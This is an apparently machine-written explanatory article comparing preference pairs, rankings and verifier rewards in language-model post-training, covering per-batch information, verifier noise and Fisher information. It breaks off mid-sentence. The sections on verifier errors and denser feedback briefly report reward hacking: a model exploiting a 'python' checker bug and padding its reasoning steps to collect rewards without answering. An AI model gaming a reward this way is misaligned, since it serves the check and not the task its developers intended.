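# Pairs, Rankings and Verifier Rewards: How Much a Language Model Learns from Each Batch of Its Own Answers

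## What are the three signals, and what does "per batch" mean?

A language model is a program that continues a text. It learns to do this from a very large body of human writing, and developers then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. This later stage, called post-training, largely uses the model's own output. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a person or another program judges them, and an update makes the model more likely to write answers like the better ones.

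The judgement can be a comparison of two answers, a ranking or scoring of a whole group, or a mark of right or wrong from a verifier. A verifier is a program that checks an answer, for instance by comparing its final number with a reference solution or by running its code against tests. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, about 40 contractors judged answers by hand, partly by ranking them. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to train a model directly on pairs, a method known as DPO. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer with the rest of its group. Developers now commonly use GRPO with verifiers.

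*GroupDPO* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer who samples many answers but trains on only one good and one bad answer loses whatever the others could have taught. Training on the whole group therefore seems to have an advantage, but how much it adds depends on how the update uses the group and on which resources one counts.

### How an answer becomes an update

A model writes an answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The sampling program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the cycle until it draws an end marker. Let $x$ stand for the prompt, $y$ for a complete answer, $y_t$ for its token number $t$, $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before that one, and $\theta$ for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The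 probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Because each draw is random, one prompt can yield many different answers. Each complete sampled answer is called a generation, or rollout. A prompt's pass rate $p$ is the probability that a generation for it is correct.

An update makes some answers more probable and others less so. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, describe a recipe that covers many current methods: sample $B$ prompts, sample a group of $G$ answers to each, and compute

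$$\hat g=\frac{1}{BG}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_{b,i}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{b,i}\mid x_b)$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{b,i}\mid x_b)$ is the direction in parameter space that raises the log-probability of answer $i$ to prompt $b$ fastest. The advantage $A_{b,i}$ is the weight of that answer. A positive weight pushes the answer's probability up, a negative weight pushes it down, and a weight of zero leaves the answer out of $\hat g$. The training program then moves the parameters a small step along $\hat g$. This method is called policy gradient, where "policy" means the model's distribution over answers.

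Suppose a model gives eight answers to one mathematics problem. A verifier gives the correct answers, $y_1$ to $y_3$, a reward of 1 and the wrong ones, $y_4$ to $y_8$, a reward of 0. If each answer's weight in the training update were its reward, the three correct answers would each have weight 1 and the five wrong ones would contribute nothing. Subtracting the group's mean reward, 3/8, changes the weights to +0.625 for correct answers and −0.375 for wrong ones, so every answer contributes to the update.

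The number subtracted is called the baseline. Subtracting it leaves the average update unchanged as long as an answer's baseline does not depend on that answer, because the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over the model's own answers. A good baseline reduces the gradient variance, which is how far the update from one batch scatters around the update that unlimited data would give. The mean of the whole group slightly violates the independence condition, since it includes the answer itself. Zhou and colleagues note that this only shrinks the update by a fixed factor, here 7/8, compared with using the mean of the other answers.

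### The formulas for pairs, rankings and groups

DPO starts from the Bradley–Terry model, in which each answer has a hidden score $r$ and the chance that answer $y_w$ beats answer $y_l$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Before DPO, developers fitted a separate reward model, a network that outputs a score, to such comparisons, then trained the language model to produce answers that scored highly. Rafailov and colleagues used a substitution to remove the need for a separate reward model.

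Suppose that training seeks the highest expected score minus a penalty for moving away from a frozen starting copy, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The penalty is $\beta$ times the KL divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two distributions. The best model for this aim gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving for $r$ yields $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. That term is the same for both answers and cancels in the difference. The model's own probabilities can therefore stand in for the hidden score. Write $s_\theta(x,y)$ for $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, with both probabilities taken for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The loss for one pair is then

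$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w)-s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its reference. Training pushes $y_w$ up and $y_l$ down with the same weight, $\beta\,\sigma(s_\theta(x,y_l)-s_\theta(x,y_w))$. At the start the model and its reference are identical, so both scores are zero and the weight is $\beta/2$. Once the preferred answer's score leads by 2, the weight has fallen to $0.12\beta$. Pairs that the model orders wrongly therefore contribute much more than pairs it already orders correctly by a clear margin.

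For a ranking of $K$ answers, the Plackett–Luce model extends the same idea. It builds the ranking from the top as a series of choices of the best remaining answer. Let $\tau(1)$ be the index of the answer in first place, $\tau(2)$ that of the answer in second place, and so on, and write $s_i$ for $s_\theta(x,y_i)$. The loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{PL}}=-\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\log\frac{e^{s_{\tau(k)}}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{s_{\tau(j)}}}$$

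With eight answers, the first fraction is the chance of picking the top answer from all eight, the second is the chance of picking the runner-up from the remaining seven, and the seventh is the chance of picking the higher-ranked of the last two. Only one answer is then left, so the sum stops at $K-1$. With $K=2$ there is only one fraction, and the loss is exactly that of DPO. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026) stress in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* that the ranking may be unreliable. People disagree, two answers may be almost equally good, and reward models make mistakes, but the formula treats the observed order as certain.

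GRPO works with scores. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026), whose runs also sampled eight answers per prompt, gives the advantage as

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-m}{S+\delta}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, $m$ the mean reward of the group, $S$ the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\delta$ a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Every token of an answer gets the same advantage, so a correct step in a wrong solution receives the same push downwards as the step that ruined it. The advantage then enters an objective that training maximises:

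$$\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;\operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\Big)$$

Here $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's probability under the current parameters divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. Clipping removes the incentive to raise this ratio above $1+\varepsilon$ when the advantage is positive, or to lower it below $1-\varepsilon$ when the advantage is negative, where $\varepsilon$ is often 0.2. The original version also subtracts a penalty for distance from the reference model. If only one update follows each round of sampling, every ratio equals 1 and clipping has no effect.

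The name GRPO covers several variants. *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, drops the distance penalty and averages over all tokens of a group at once, which gives long answers more influence. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) leaves out the divisions by length and by the standard deviation.

### Who judges, in what form, and with which update

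Comparing "preference pairs" with "verifier rewards" mixes three separate choices. The first is the judge, which may be a person, a judge model such as a reward model, or a verifier. The second is the form of the judgement, which may be a pair, a ranking or a score. The third is the update rule that turns the judgement into weights on answers.

A developer can convert one form of signal into another before it reaches the language model. Sorting scores gives a ranking but loses the distances between the scores, and picking two answers from a ranking gives a pair but loses the rest of the order. Converting in the other direction requires fitting a model. InstructGPT's developers did both. Their contractors ranked between four and nine answers to a prompt, and the developers split each ranking into all its pairs. They then trained a reward model on the pairs to produce scores, and used those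 scores to train the language model with PPO (proximal policy optimization), the older reinforcement-learning algorithm from which GRPO descends.

Comparisons between methods can change several of these things at once. In *DeepSeekMath*, DPO learned from pairs of answers that the starting model had written beforehand and a correctness rule had sorted, while GRPO learned from a reward model's scores on fresh answers from the model in training. A gap between their results could come from the judge, the form of the signal, the update rule or the age of the answers.

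Lanchantin and colleagues used the same judge for GRPO and DPO. For mathematics, the judge was the verifier Math-Verify. GRPO used the verifier's 0 or 1 as the reward, while DPO used a pair consisting of one randomly chosen correct answer and one randomly chosen incorrect one. For open-ended requests, where no program can check the answer, the judge was the reward model Athene-RM-8B. GRPO used its raw scores, and DPO paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. The two methods performed similarly when both worked on fresh answers.

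A verifier's marks can also be used in a ranking loss. In *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) treat a single verifier's marks as an incomplete ranking, with every correct answer above every incorrect one and no order within either set. Their loss adds up the Plackett–Luce probabilities of all complete rankings consistent with the incomplete one. DPO, Plackett–Luce and GRPO can therefore all train on the same 0/1 marks, and a fair test of pairs against groups has to use the same judge for both.

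### What each method keeps of eight answers

In the earlier problem with three correct answers and five wrong ones, the eight answers make 28 pairs. Of these, 15 contain one correct answer and one wrong one. The other 13 contain two answers with the same mark, so the verifier's marks don't show which is better.

| Update | What it uses | Answers with a weight | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|
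| DPO on one pair | One of the 15 mixed pairs | 2 | Six answers and 14 mixed pairs |
| DPO on all mixed pairs | All 15 mixed pairs | 8 | None of the marks |
| Plackett–Luce on the marks | "These three above those five" | 8 | None of the marks |
| Plackett–Luce on a full ranking | A complete order from a person or judge model | 8 | The distances between scores |
| GRPO | Eight rewards | 8 | The general level and scale of the rewards |

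Using a single pair is wasteful because it leaves six of the eight answers out of the update, although sampling eight answers instead of two made it more likely that there would be both a right and a wrong answer to pair. DPO can also use more than one pair. Leng and colleagues average the DPO loss over every combination of a correct and an incorrect answer, so all eight answers contribute to the update. Older work used extra pairs too. In one experiment, Rafailov and colleagues sampled four completions per prompt and made six pairs from them.

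A full ranking contains more information than a verifier can supply. Eight answers have 40,320 possible orders, and 720 of them put the three correct answers on top. A reward model produces one of the 40,320, which may place a tidy solution above a rambling one but may also place a fluent wrong answer above a clumsy right one. Yamashita and colleagues avoid inventing a full order by treating all 720 orders with the correct answers on top as equally acceptable.

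In GRPO the standard deviation of the eight rewards is 0.484, so each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.29 and each wrong answer −0.77. (Software that divides by $G-1$ in the standard deviation gets +1.21 and −0.72.) Rewards of +1 and −1, which *DAPO* uses, give the same advantages as 1 and 0, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancels any shift or stretch applied to all the rewards. An answer's weight does depend on the rewards of the other answers. If seven of the eight had been correct, each correct answer would have received only +0.38 and the wrong one −2.65. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) treats this dependence as a real difference from DPO, where the weight on a pair does not depend on any other answers, even though Zhou and colleagues show that the GRPO gradient can be written as an average over pairs.

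If all eight answers had received the same mark, the model would have learned nothing from them under either method. DPO would have had no mixed pair to train on, and every GRPO advantage would have been zero. Such a set is called a uniform group.

### Per batch of what?

A batch is all the generations used for one update, so its size is the number of prompts $B$ times the group size $G$. Papers often use the word differently. *DAPO* reports a prompt batch of 512 with 16 answers per prompt, which makes 8,192 generations per round of sampling. These are divided among 16 updates, so each update uses 512 generations. *DeepSeekMath* reports 64 answers per question, a training batch size of 1,024 and one update per round. The 1,024 could refer to answers, which would mean 16 questions per update, or to questions, which would mean 65,536 answers per update.

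Even with the batch pinned down, "how much does the model learn" still needs a denominator, and at least five are in use.

Measuring **per generation** is natural when writing the answers takes most of the compute. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) fixes the total number of generations, $N=B\times G$, and varies the split between prompts ($B$) and answers per prompt ($G$). For example, 64 generations can be eight answers to each of 8 prompts or two answers to each of 32.

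**Per prompt.** Good problems with checkable answers can be scarce. For DAPO, the developers collected 17,000 mathematics problems and had a language model rewrite questions so that every answer was an integer that a simple rule could check. If the supply of such problems limits training, generating more answers to the same prompt may be worthwhile even when the model learns less from each extra answer than it would from a new problem.

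Learning **per label** matters when people judge the answers, because labels are then the main expense. InstructGPT's developers asked for rankings in order to collect comparisons faster. A ranking of four answers yields 6 pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36, but those pairs are far from independent. When the developers shuffled all pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass, so they kept the pairs from each prompt together and averaged their losses. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the averaging also keeps prompts with many answers from dominating. The labels were also noisy, with contractors agreeing with one another about 73% of the time. A verifier makes labels cheap, so learning per label then matters much less.

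"Per batch" can mean per update. *DAPO* reports a score of 50 points on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, using half as many training steps as a comparable DeepSeek model that scored 47. Its method keeps sampling until the batch holds only prompts with both correct and incorrect answers. Each update therefore uses more generations than the batch contains, so half the steps need not mean half the generations.

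**Per hour of computing.** Hardware can generate many answers at once far more easily than it can train on them. *Not All Rollouts are Useful* (Xu, Savani and colleagues, 2025) timed both stages for a model with three billion parameters. Going from 8 to 512 simultaneous answers per processor cut the generation time per token by a factor of 21, but the update ran out of memory beyond 32 answers per processor and had to be split into smaller portions, which slowed it down. The paper proposes generating many answers and training only on a few with the widest spread of rewards. With four answers from the running example, the method would keep two correct and two wrong ones, with advantages of +1 and −1. In the paper's tests, it reached the best accuracy of ordinary GRPO at least 1.7 times faster in elapsed time.

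The same trade-off can reverse a comparison between pairs and groups. Suppose, for illustration, that writing an answer takes 1 unit of time and training on it takes 3. GRPO on all eight answers then takes 8 + 24 = 32 units, and DPO on a single pair from the eight takes 8 + 6 = 14. DPO is better per generation only if the model learns more from the pair than from the whole group, but it is better per hour if the model learns more than 44% as much. If training on an answer takes only 0.2 units, that threshold rises to 88%. Long chains of reasoning bring training closer to this second case, because in many systems the whole batch has to wait for its longest answers to finish.

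## How many bits of feedback can each signal carry?

A single pair is cheaper to train on than a group of eight answers, but it may also have less to teach. Information theory sets an upper limit on what a judgement can teach, measured in bits. One bit is the information gained from a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If a judgement has several possible outcomes with probabilities $q_1,q_2,\dots$, its entropy is

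$$H=-\sum_i q_i\log_2 q_i$$

Entropy is the average number of bits you gain by learning the outcome. With $n$ possible outcomes, the entropy is at most $\log_2 n$, which it reaches when all of them are equally likely. It is zero when one outcome is certain in advance.

### The ceilings for eight answers

A judge who compares eight answers in four separate pairs gives four yes-or-no results, which carry at most 4 bits. Naming the best and the worst of the eight selects one of 8 × 7 = 56 combinations, or 5.8 bits. A full ranking selects one of 40,320 orders, or 15.3 bits. The ranking also determines the results of all 28 possible pairs, but it carries fewer than 28 bits because many of those results follow from others. For example, if A beats B and B beats C, then A must also beat C.

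The entropy of a verifier's verdict depends on the pass rate $p$:

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This is 1 bit at $p=0.5$, 0.47 bits at $p=0.1$ and 0.08 bits at $p=0.01$. Eight independent verdicts carry eight times as much.

| Feedback on eight answers | Ceiling in bits |
|---|---|
| Four separate pairs | 4.0 |
| Best and worst | 5.8 |
| Full ranking | 15.3 |
| Eight verdicts, $p=0.5$ | 8.0 |
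| Eight verdicts, $p=0.1$ | 3.8 |
| Eight scores from 1 to 10 | 26.6 |

The last row uses the maximum that *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) gives for a ten-point scale, 3.3 bits per answer. A reward stored as a 16-bit number could carry up to 16 bits per answer, though few judges make distinctions that fine. By this count, a full ranking can always carry more bits than eight verdicts. The verdicts can carry more than the choice of best and worst only when the pass rate is between roughly 20% and 80%.

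A DPO pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, picked at random from the eight, gives the verdicts on those two answers and almost no information about the other six. At $p=0.5$, the pair therefore keeps about 2 of the 8 bits.

The verdicts on eight answers can carry even fewer than $8\cdot H(p)$ bits, because that figure measures the uncertainty before anyone has read the answers. If a mathematics problem has only one correct result, answers that end in the same number must get the same verdict. The blog post *sft v rl* (2025) works out the consequence for a simple model of such a task. If the answers end in $M$ different results, at most one of those results is right, so there are $M+1$ possible patterns of verdicts, which carry at most $\log_2(M+1)$ bits. For eight answers, the limit is at most 3.2 bits. In the running example, with three correct answers and five wrong ones that all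 differ, it is 2.8 bits.

### When the judge makes mistakes

The ceilings so far assume that the judge makes no mistakes. If a verifier gives the wrong verdict with probability $e$, whether the answer is right or wrong, then at a pass rate of 50% each verdict carries $1-H(e)$ bits about correctness. That is 0.53 bits at an error rate of 10%, 0.19 at 25%, and 0 at 50%. Eight verdicts with a 10% error rate therefore carry about 4.2 bits instead of 8.

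The same formula applies to people who compare pairs. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other 73% of the time. If they erred independently and equally often, their error rate was about 16%, and one comparison carried at most 0.36 bits.

Automatic judges differ widely in how much information their verdicts carry. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model used as the checker rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. When half the answers are correct, a verdict from the rule-based checker carries about 0.75 bits and one from the language model about 0.20.

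Errors also come in clusters. A checker that cannot parse the notation of one problem may reject every correct answer to it, so the other answers in the group cannot offset the error. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between checker failures on eight answers to the same prompt, although shared difficulty may explain part of it. Adding judges helps less than their number suggests, since the errors of nine leading judge models overlapped so much that together they were equivalent to about two independent votes.

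For training, the direction of the average update matters as well as the bit count. When the update subtracts the group's mean reward, random errors multiply the average update by

$$J=1-\text{false-positive rate}-\text{false-negative rate}$$

With 10% errors in both directions, $J$ is 0.8, so the average update shrinks by a fifth while the information falls by almost half. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) concludes that errors mostly slow training when $J$ is positive, and that more computing cannot make training work when $J$ is zero or negative. Entropy doesn't show whether $J$ is positive or negative. A verifier that is always wrong carries a full bit per verdict at $p=0.5$, because a person who knew about the fault could reverse every mark. GRPO uses the marks as given, so it would train the model to give wrong answers.

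Some models learn well from very noisy verdicts. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, so each verdict carried only 0.03 bits at a 50% pass rate. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed when the rewards for only 30% of questions were reversed. Errors that a model can learn to exploit are more dangerous than random ones. In a set of arithmetic runs, a checker that wrongly rewarded answers containing "python" reduced accuracy to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker.

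### The argument from bits per token

Because verdicts carry little information, some people have concluded that reinforcement learning is an extremely inefficient way to train language models. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compares reinforcement learning with pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. Specifying one token out of a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. But a partly trained model can already guess much of the text, so Ord estimates that each token supplies about 3 bits for most of pretraining.

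In reinforcement learning with a verifier, the model gets at most 1 bit of feedback per answer, and only after writing the whole answer. For reasoning answers of more than 10,000 tokens, that is less than 0.0001 bits per token. Ord considers a million tokens a reasonable guess for long agentic tasks, in which case the yield would be less than a millionth of a bit per token.

A verdict carries even less information when success is rare. Suppose a model gives the correct next token a probability of 1 in 100,000. Showing it that token supplies $\log_2(100{,}000)=16.6$ bits. Telling it whether its own guess was right supplies only 0.00018 bits on average, because the verdict is almost always "wrong". If every tenfold increase in the pass rate takes about the same amount of compute, then a model trained from scratch spends most of its training at pass rates so low that verdicts carry almost no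 information.

A correct worked example can carry much more information than a verdict. *sft v rl* shows that an example the model would have produced with probability $\alpha$ can carry $\log_2(1/\alpha)$ bits, or about 20 bits for a one-in-a-million solution. This advantage depends on getting the example from elsewhere, because finding it among the model's own answers takes about $1/\alpha$ generations, which brings the average below 1 bit per generation again.

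John Schulman used a similar count to predict how many parameters reinforcement learning needs to adjust. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) reports runs with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original model and trains a small add-on whose size depends on a setting called the rank. About 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 answers each produce at most 320,000 bits of verdicts. Even at rank 1, the add-on for Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million parameters, which should be ample. In the lab's reinforcement-learning runs, rank 1 matched training the full model.

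The argument behind the prediction looks separately at the two factors in the update for one answer, the gradient and the advantage. The gradient may have billions of components, but anyone with the model and the answer could compute it without consulting the verifier. Only the advantage depends on the judgement. By a theorem called the data-processing inequality, calculations on a set of inputs cannot create information that the inputs lack. Hence

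$$I(\text{update};\text{reward function}\mid\text{history})\le H(\text{advantage})$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. If the advantage can take only a few values, the update from one answer contains only a few bits about what the verifier rewards, however long the answer and however large the model.

Schulman presents this as an upper bound that may apply only to policy-gradient methods. An algorithm that also learned to predict its surroundings could extract more from each attempt. The amount learned can be far below the bound. If a model never succeeds, every reward is the same, so the entropy is zero and the model learns nothing.

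In a later essay, *How well does RL scale*, Ord estimates that reinforcement learning would need about a million times more computing to produce a gain like that between successive GPT generations, and links this to the low information yield. A yield that is lower by a constant factor cannot explain such poor scaling by itself. If each bit takes 10,000 times as much computing, the curve of performance against the logarithm of computing moves sideways but keeps its slope. The curve becomes flatter only if the yield falls faster during reinforcement learning than during pretraining, which could happen if answers grow longer as training proceeds.

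### Why a few bits can be enough

Reinforcement learning often improves a language model a great deal within a few hundred updates, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it teaches almost nothing. Plain imitation of the model's own correct answers also tends to work less well in practice than policy-gradient training, even though imitation has the higher bit count because it gets a training signal from every token.

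A likely reason is that most of the information in a text concerns its exact wording, much of which has little to do with whether a solution is correct, while a verdict is directly about correctness. A pretrained model also already knows language and a good deal of mathematics, so it may need only a small change to use them reliably. Verdicts alone would therefore fail to teach a model a language from scratch, because it would need far more bits than they could supply.

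*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah et al., 2026) makes a similar distinction. It estimates that $k$ answers carry at most $k$ times the entropy of one reward in useful information. Features that affect success correlate with high rewards, while irrelevant features vary at random and cancel out over many fresh answers. A worked solution without a reward offers no comparable way to separate the two, so a model that imitates it has to absorb both.

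To test the idea, they trained only 13 parameters of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. GRPO raised accuracy from 76% to 91%, while imitating worked solutions raised it only to 83%. With 120 parameters, the figures were 95% and 84%. Training used 7,500 problems, with four answers to each and three passes, which gave 90,000 verdicts and so at most 90,000 bits of feedback. The 13 trained numbers occupied 26 bytes, or 208 bits, so the change to the model took up about 0.2% of that maximum.

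The experiment is weaker evidence about skills that a model doesn't already have. Similar problems may have appeared in the Qwen models' pretraining data, and a Llama model barely improved when Morris and colleagues trained fewer than five of its parameters. The comparison with imitation also varies both the training method and the source of the solutions, since the imitated solutions did not come from the model.

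### Does denser feedback teach more?

If the number of bits determined how much a model learns, it should learn more from a reward for every step or token than from a single verdict at the end. *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?* (Gernitis, 2026), a Stanford student project, compared these three kinds of reward in 54 runs with the same GRPO algorithm. Qwen3-1.7B-Base received either one verdict per answer, a score for each reasoning step from a separate reward model, or a score for each token based on the probability a larger teacher model assigned to it.

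Training a rank-1 add-on worked about as well as training the full model in all three cases. This is only weak evidence against the bit count, because each run used just 1,600 answers and even the smallest add-on may have had enough capacity for everything the model could learn from them. The accuracies are more direct evidence. The rank-1 runs started at 37.5% on held-out problems and reached 55% with one verdict per answer and 43% with feedback on every token. With step scores, accuracy rose to 47% and then fell to zero, because the model had learned to collect rewards by writing more and more steps until it hit the length limit without giving an answer.

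With 100 test problems, differences of a few points could be due to chance. Unlike the verdicts, the teacher's scores also rewarded resemblance to the teacher rather than correctness. Denser feedback can work much better when it moves the model toward better answers. Gernitis cites a Thinking Machines Lab report of a 50- to 100-fold speed-up from token-level scores.

The blog post *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* isolates the effect of the bits more cleanly with a much simpler experiment, in which a small neural network had to memorise one number between 1 and $N$. When the network saw the number, it needed two attempts regardless of $N$. With only "right" or "wrong" as feedback, it needed 19 attempts for $N=10$, 129 for $N=100$ and 599 for $N=500$. This fits the entropy formula, since for $N=100$ a verdict on one guess carries 0.08 bits and the number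 itself contains 6.6. But with a reward for getting closer, which should have carried more information, the network needed 7,004 attempts for $N=10$ and did not succeed within 10,000 for the larger values. The post's version with a language model hardly ever converged, so the result is only weak direct evidence about language models.

### Why the ceiling is not a measure of learning

Training on random rewards can make a model more accurate. A coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, but none of it concerns whether an answer is correct. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, prove that such rewards carry no information about correctness, then use them to train versions of the model OLMo-2 saved at different points in pretraining. One version started at 13.5% on synthetic arithmetic problems and gained 26.8 points on average, mostly because four of eight runs reached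 between 59% and 77.5%. A slightly earlier version gained only 4.3 points from random rewards but 79.5 from correct ones. A later version lost 11.8 points on average with random rewards.

The prompts seem to matter. When Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, accuracy in one run still rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never went above 23%. Random updates can apparently strengthen useful habits the model already has, so a gain in accuracy does not prove that the model learned anything from the verdicts.

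A ranking can have the opposite problem of carrying many useless bits. In the running example, knowing which three of the eight answers are correct takes $\log_2 56=5.8$ bits. The other 9.5 bits of a full ranking describe the order among the three correct answers and among the five wrong ones. If only correctness matters, those 9.5 bits are noise, but a model trained to reproduce the full order will still fit them.

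For an essay or a piece of advice, a developer may want the model to learn how good answers rank against each other. *LLM-as-a-Coach* points out that once many answers get the highest possible score, reinforcement learning can no longer distinguish between them. A finer judgement then adds information, if the judge can make it reliably.

Averages also hide the difference between common and rare outcomes. At a pass rate of 10%, a success carries $\log_2 10=3.3$ bits and a failure only 0.15, for an average of 0.47. *sft v rl* quotes the researcher Rishabh Agarwal's view that confirming a one-in-a-million solution should change the model more than confirming a one-in-ten solution. Whether this happens depends on the update rule. If the rule only subtracts the mean reward, a correct answer gets an advantage of +0.5 when four of eight answers are correct and +0.875 when only one is. GRPO also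 divides by the standard deviation, which raises these advantages to +1 and +2.65.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further by maximising $\log p$ instead of $p$. The gradient of $\log p$ is the gradient of $p$ divided by $p$, so a prompt with a pass rate of 1% gets 50 times the weight of one with a pass rate of 50%. *ANCORA* (2026) does this by dividing each reward's distance from the group mean by the mean itself. A correct answer then gets +1 when half the group is correct and +7 when it is the only correct one among eight. The verdicts are the same under all three rules, so the number of bits is too.

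An update rule can also leave information unused. At a pass rate of 50%, eight correct answers in a row have a probability of 1 in 256, so they provide 8 bits, but GRPO makes no update when every answer in a group gets the same reward. Even in groups with both correct and incorrect answers, some rare successes get too little weight. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) found that GRPO seldom reinforced correct solutions that the model was unlikely to produce, and proposed reducing the reward for more probable correct solutions by up to a quarter.

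## How much more does a ranking teach than separate pairs?

Measured in bits, a full ranking of eight answers can carry almost four times as much information as four separate pairs. But bits only measure how unpredictable a judgement is, while a developer wants to know how much better one answer is than another. Statisticians treat this as a problem of estimating the answers' hidden scores as accurately as possible from a given number of noisy judgements.

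### What a comparison is worth

Fisher information measures how strongly the outcome of a judgement depends on a hidden score. As an answer's score $s$ changes, the log-probability of an outcome with probability $q$ changes at the rate $\partial\log q/\partial s$. The Fisher information is the variance of this rate over all possible outcomes. Information from independent judgements adds up, and one divided by the total is the smallest variance that an unbiased estimate of the score can have if the other scores are known. With enough data, maximum likelihood, which chooses the scores that make the observed judgements most probable, comes close to this limit.

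Under the Bradley–Terry model, answer A beats answer B with probability $p=\sigma(s_A-s_B)$. The rate for A's score is $1-p$ if A wins and $-p$ if it loses, so its variance is $p(1-p)$, or 1/4 when the answers are equally good. The comparison gives the same amount of information about B's score, for a total of 1/2. With several unknown scores, the Fisher information is a matrix, and this sum of its diagonal entries is called the trace.

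When a judge picks the best of $m$ equally good answers, each wins with probability $1/m$, and the choice carries $\frac1m(1-\frac1m)$ of information about each score, or $1-\frac1m$ in total. A Plackett–Luce ranking of $K$ answers is a series of such choices, with $m$ falling from $K$ to 1, for a total of

$$\sum_{m=1}^{K}\Big(1-\frac1m\Big)=K-H_K,\qquad H_K=1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1K$$

where $H_K$ is called the $K$th harmonic number. For two answers the formula gives 1/2, as it should. For eight, $H_8$ is 2.72 and the total is 5.28, the same as for 10.6 independent pairs, although the ranking contains 28. Naming only the best of the eight gives 7/8, or 1.75 pairs.

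| Answers | Pairs within the ranking | Worth of the full ranking, in pairs | Worth of the winner alone, in pairs | Separate pairs from the same answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.8 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 8 | 28 | 10.6 | 1.75 | 4 |
| 16 | 120 | 25.2 | 1.9 | 8 |
| 64 | 2,016 | 118.5 | 2.0 | 32 |

The advantage of rankings per judgement therefore grows almost in proportion to the length of the ranking, but their advantage per generated answer is much smaller. Eight answers yield 2.6 times as much information when a judge ranks them all together as when the judge compares them in four separate pairs, and this ratio can never exceed 4, however many answers there are.

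Four separate pairs also leave the order of the answers incomplete. If A is compared only with B, and C only with D, the results don't determine whether A is better than C. This matters less in training than in a tournament, because a network uses the same parameters for all answers, so what it learns from one pair can carry over to others.

Separate pairs can teach more than the ranking if labels are cheap. If judges compared all 28 pairs separately, with fresh errors each time, the same eight answers would yield 28 pairs' worth of information instead of the ranking's 10.6. The number of independent judgements limits what a developer can learn here, rather than the answers themselves.

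A full ranking is still worth many separate pairs when the answers are unequal. When one answer leads by 2 and wins 88% of the time, the comparison has a trace of only 0.21. Suppose three of the eight answers are equally good and lead the other five, which are also equally good, by 2. The trace of a full ranking then falls from 5.28 to about 4.6, but the trace of a randomly chosen pair falls proportionally more, from 0.5 to 0.34. The ranking is now worth about 13 such pairs.

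### Naming the winner or ranking the top few

A developer may only want to find the best answer and not need every score. Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model*, studied this problem for a fixed set of $n$ items. In each round, an algorithm selects $k$ items and receives a judgement on them. It has to find, with probability at least $1-\delta$, an item that would beat the best one with a probability above $\frac12-\epsilon$. With pairs, the number of rounds needed is of the order

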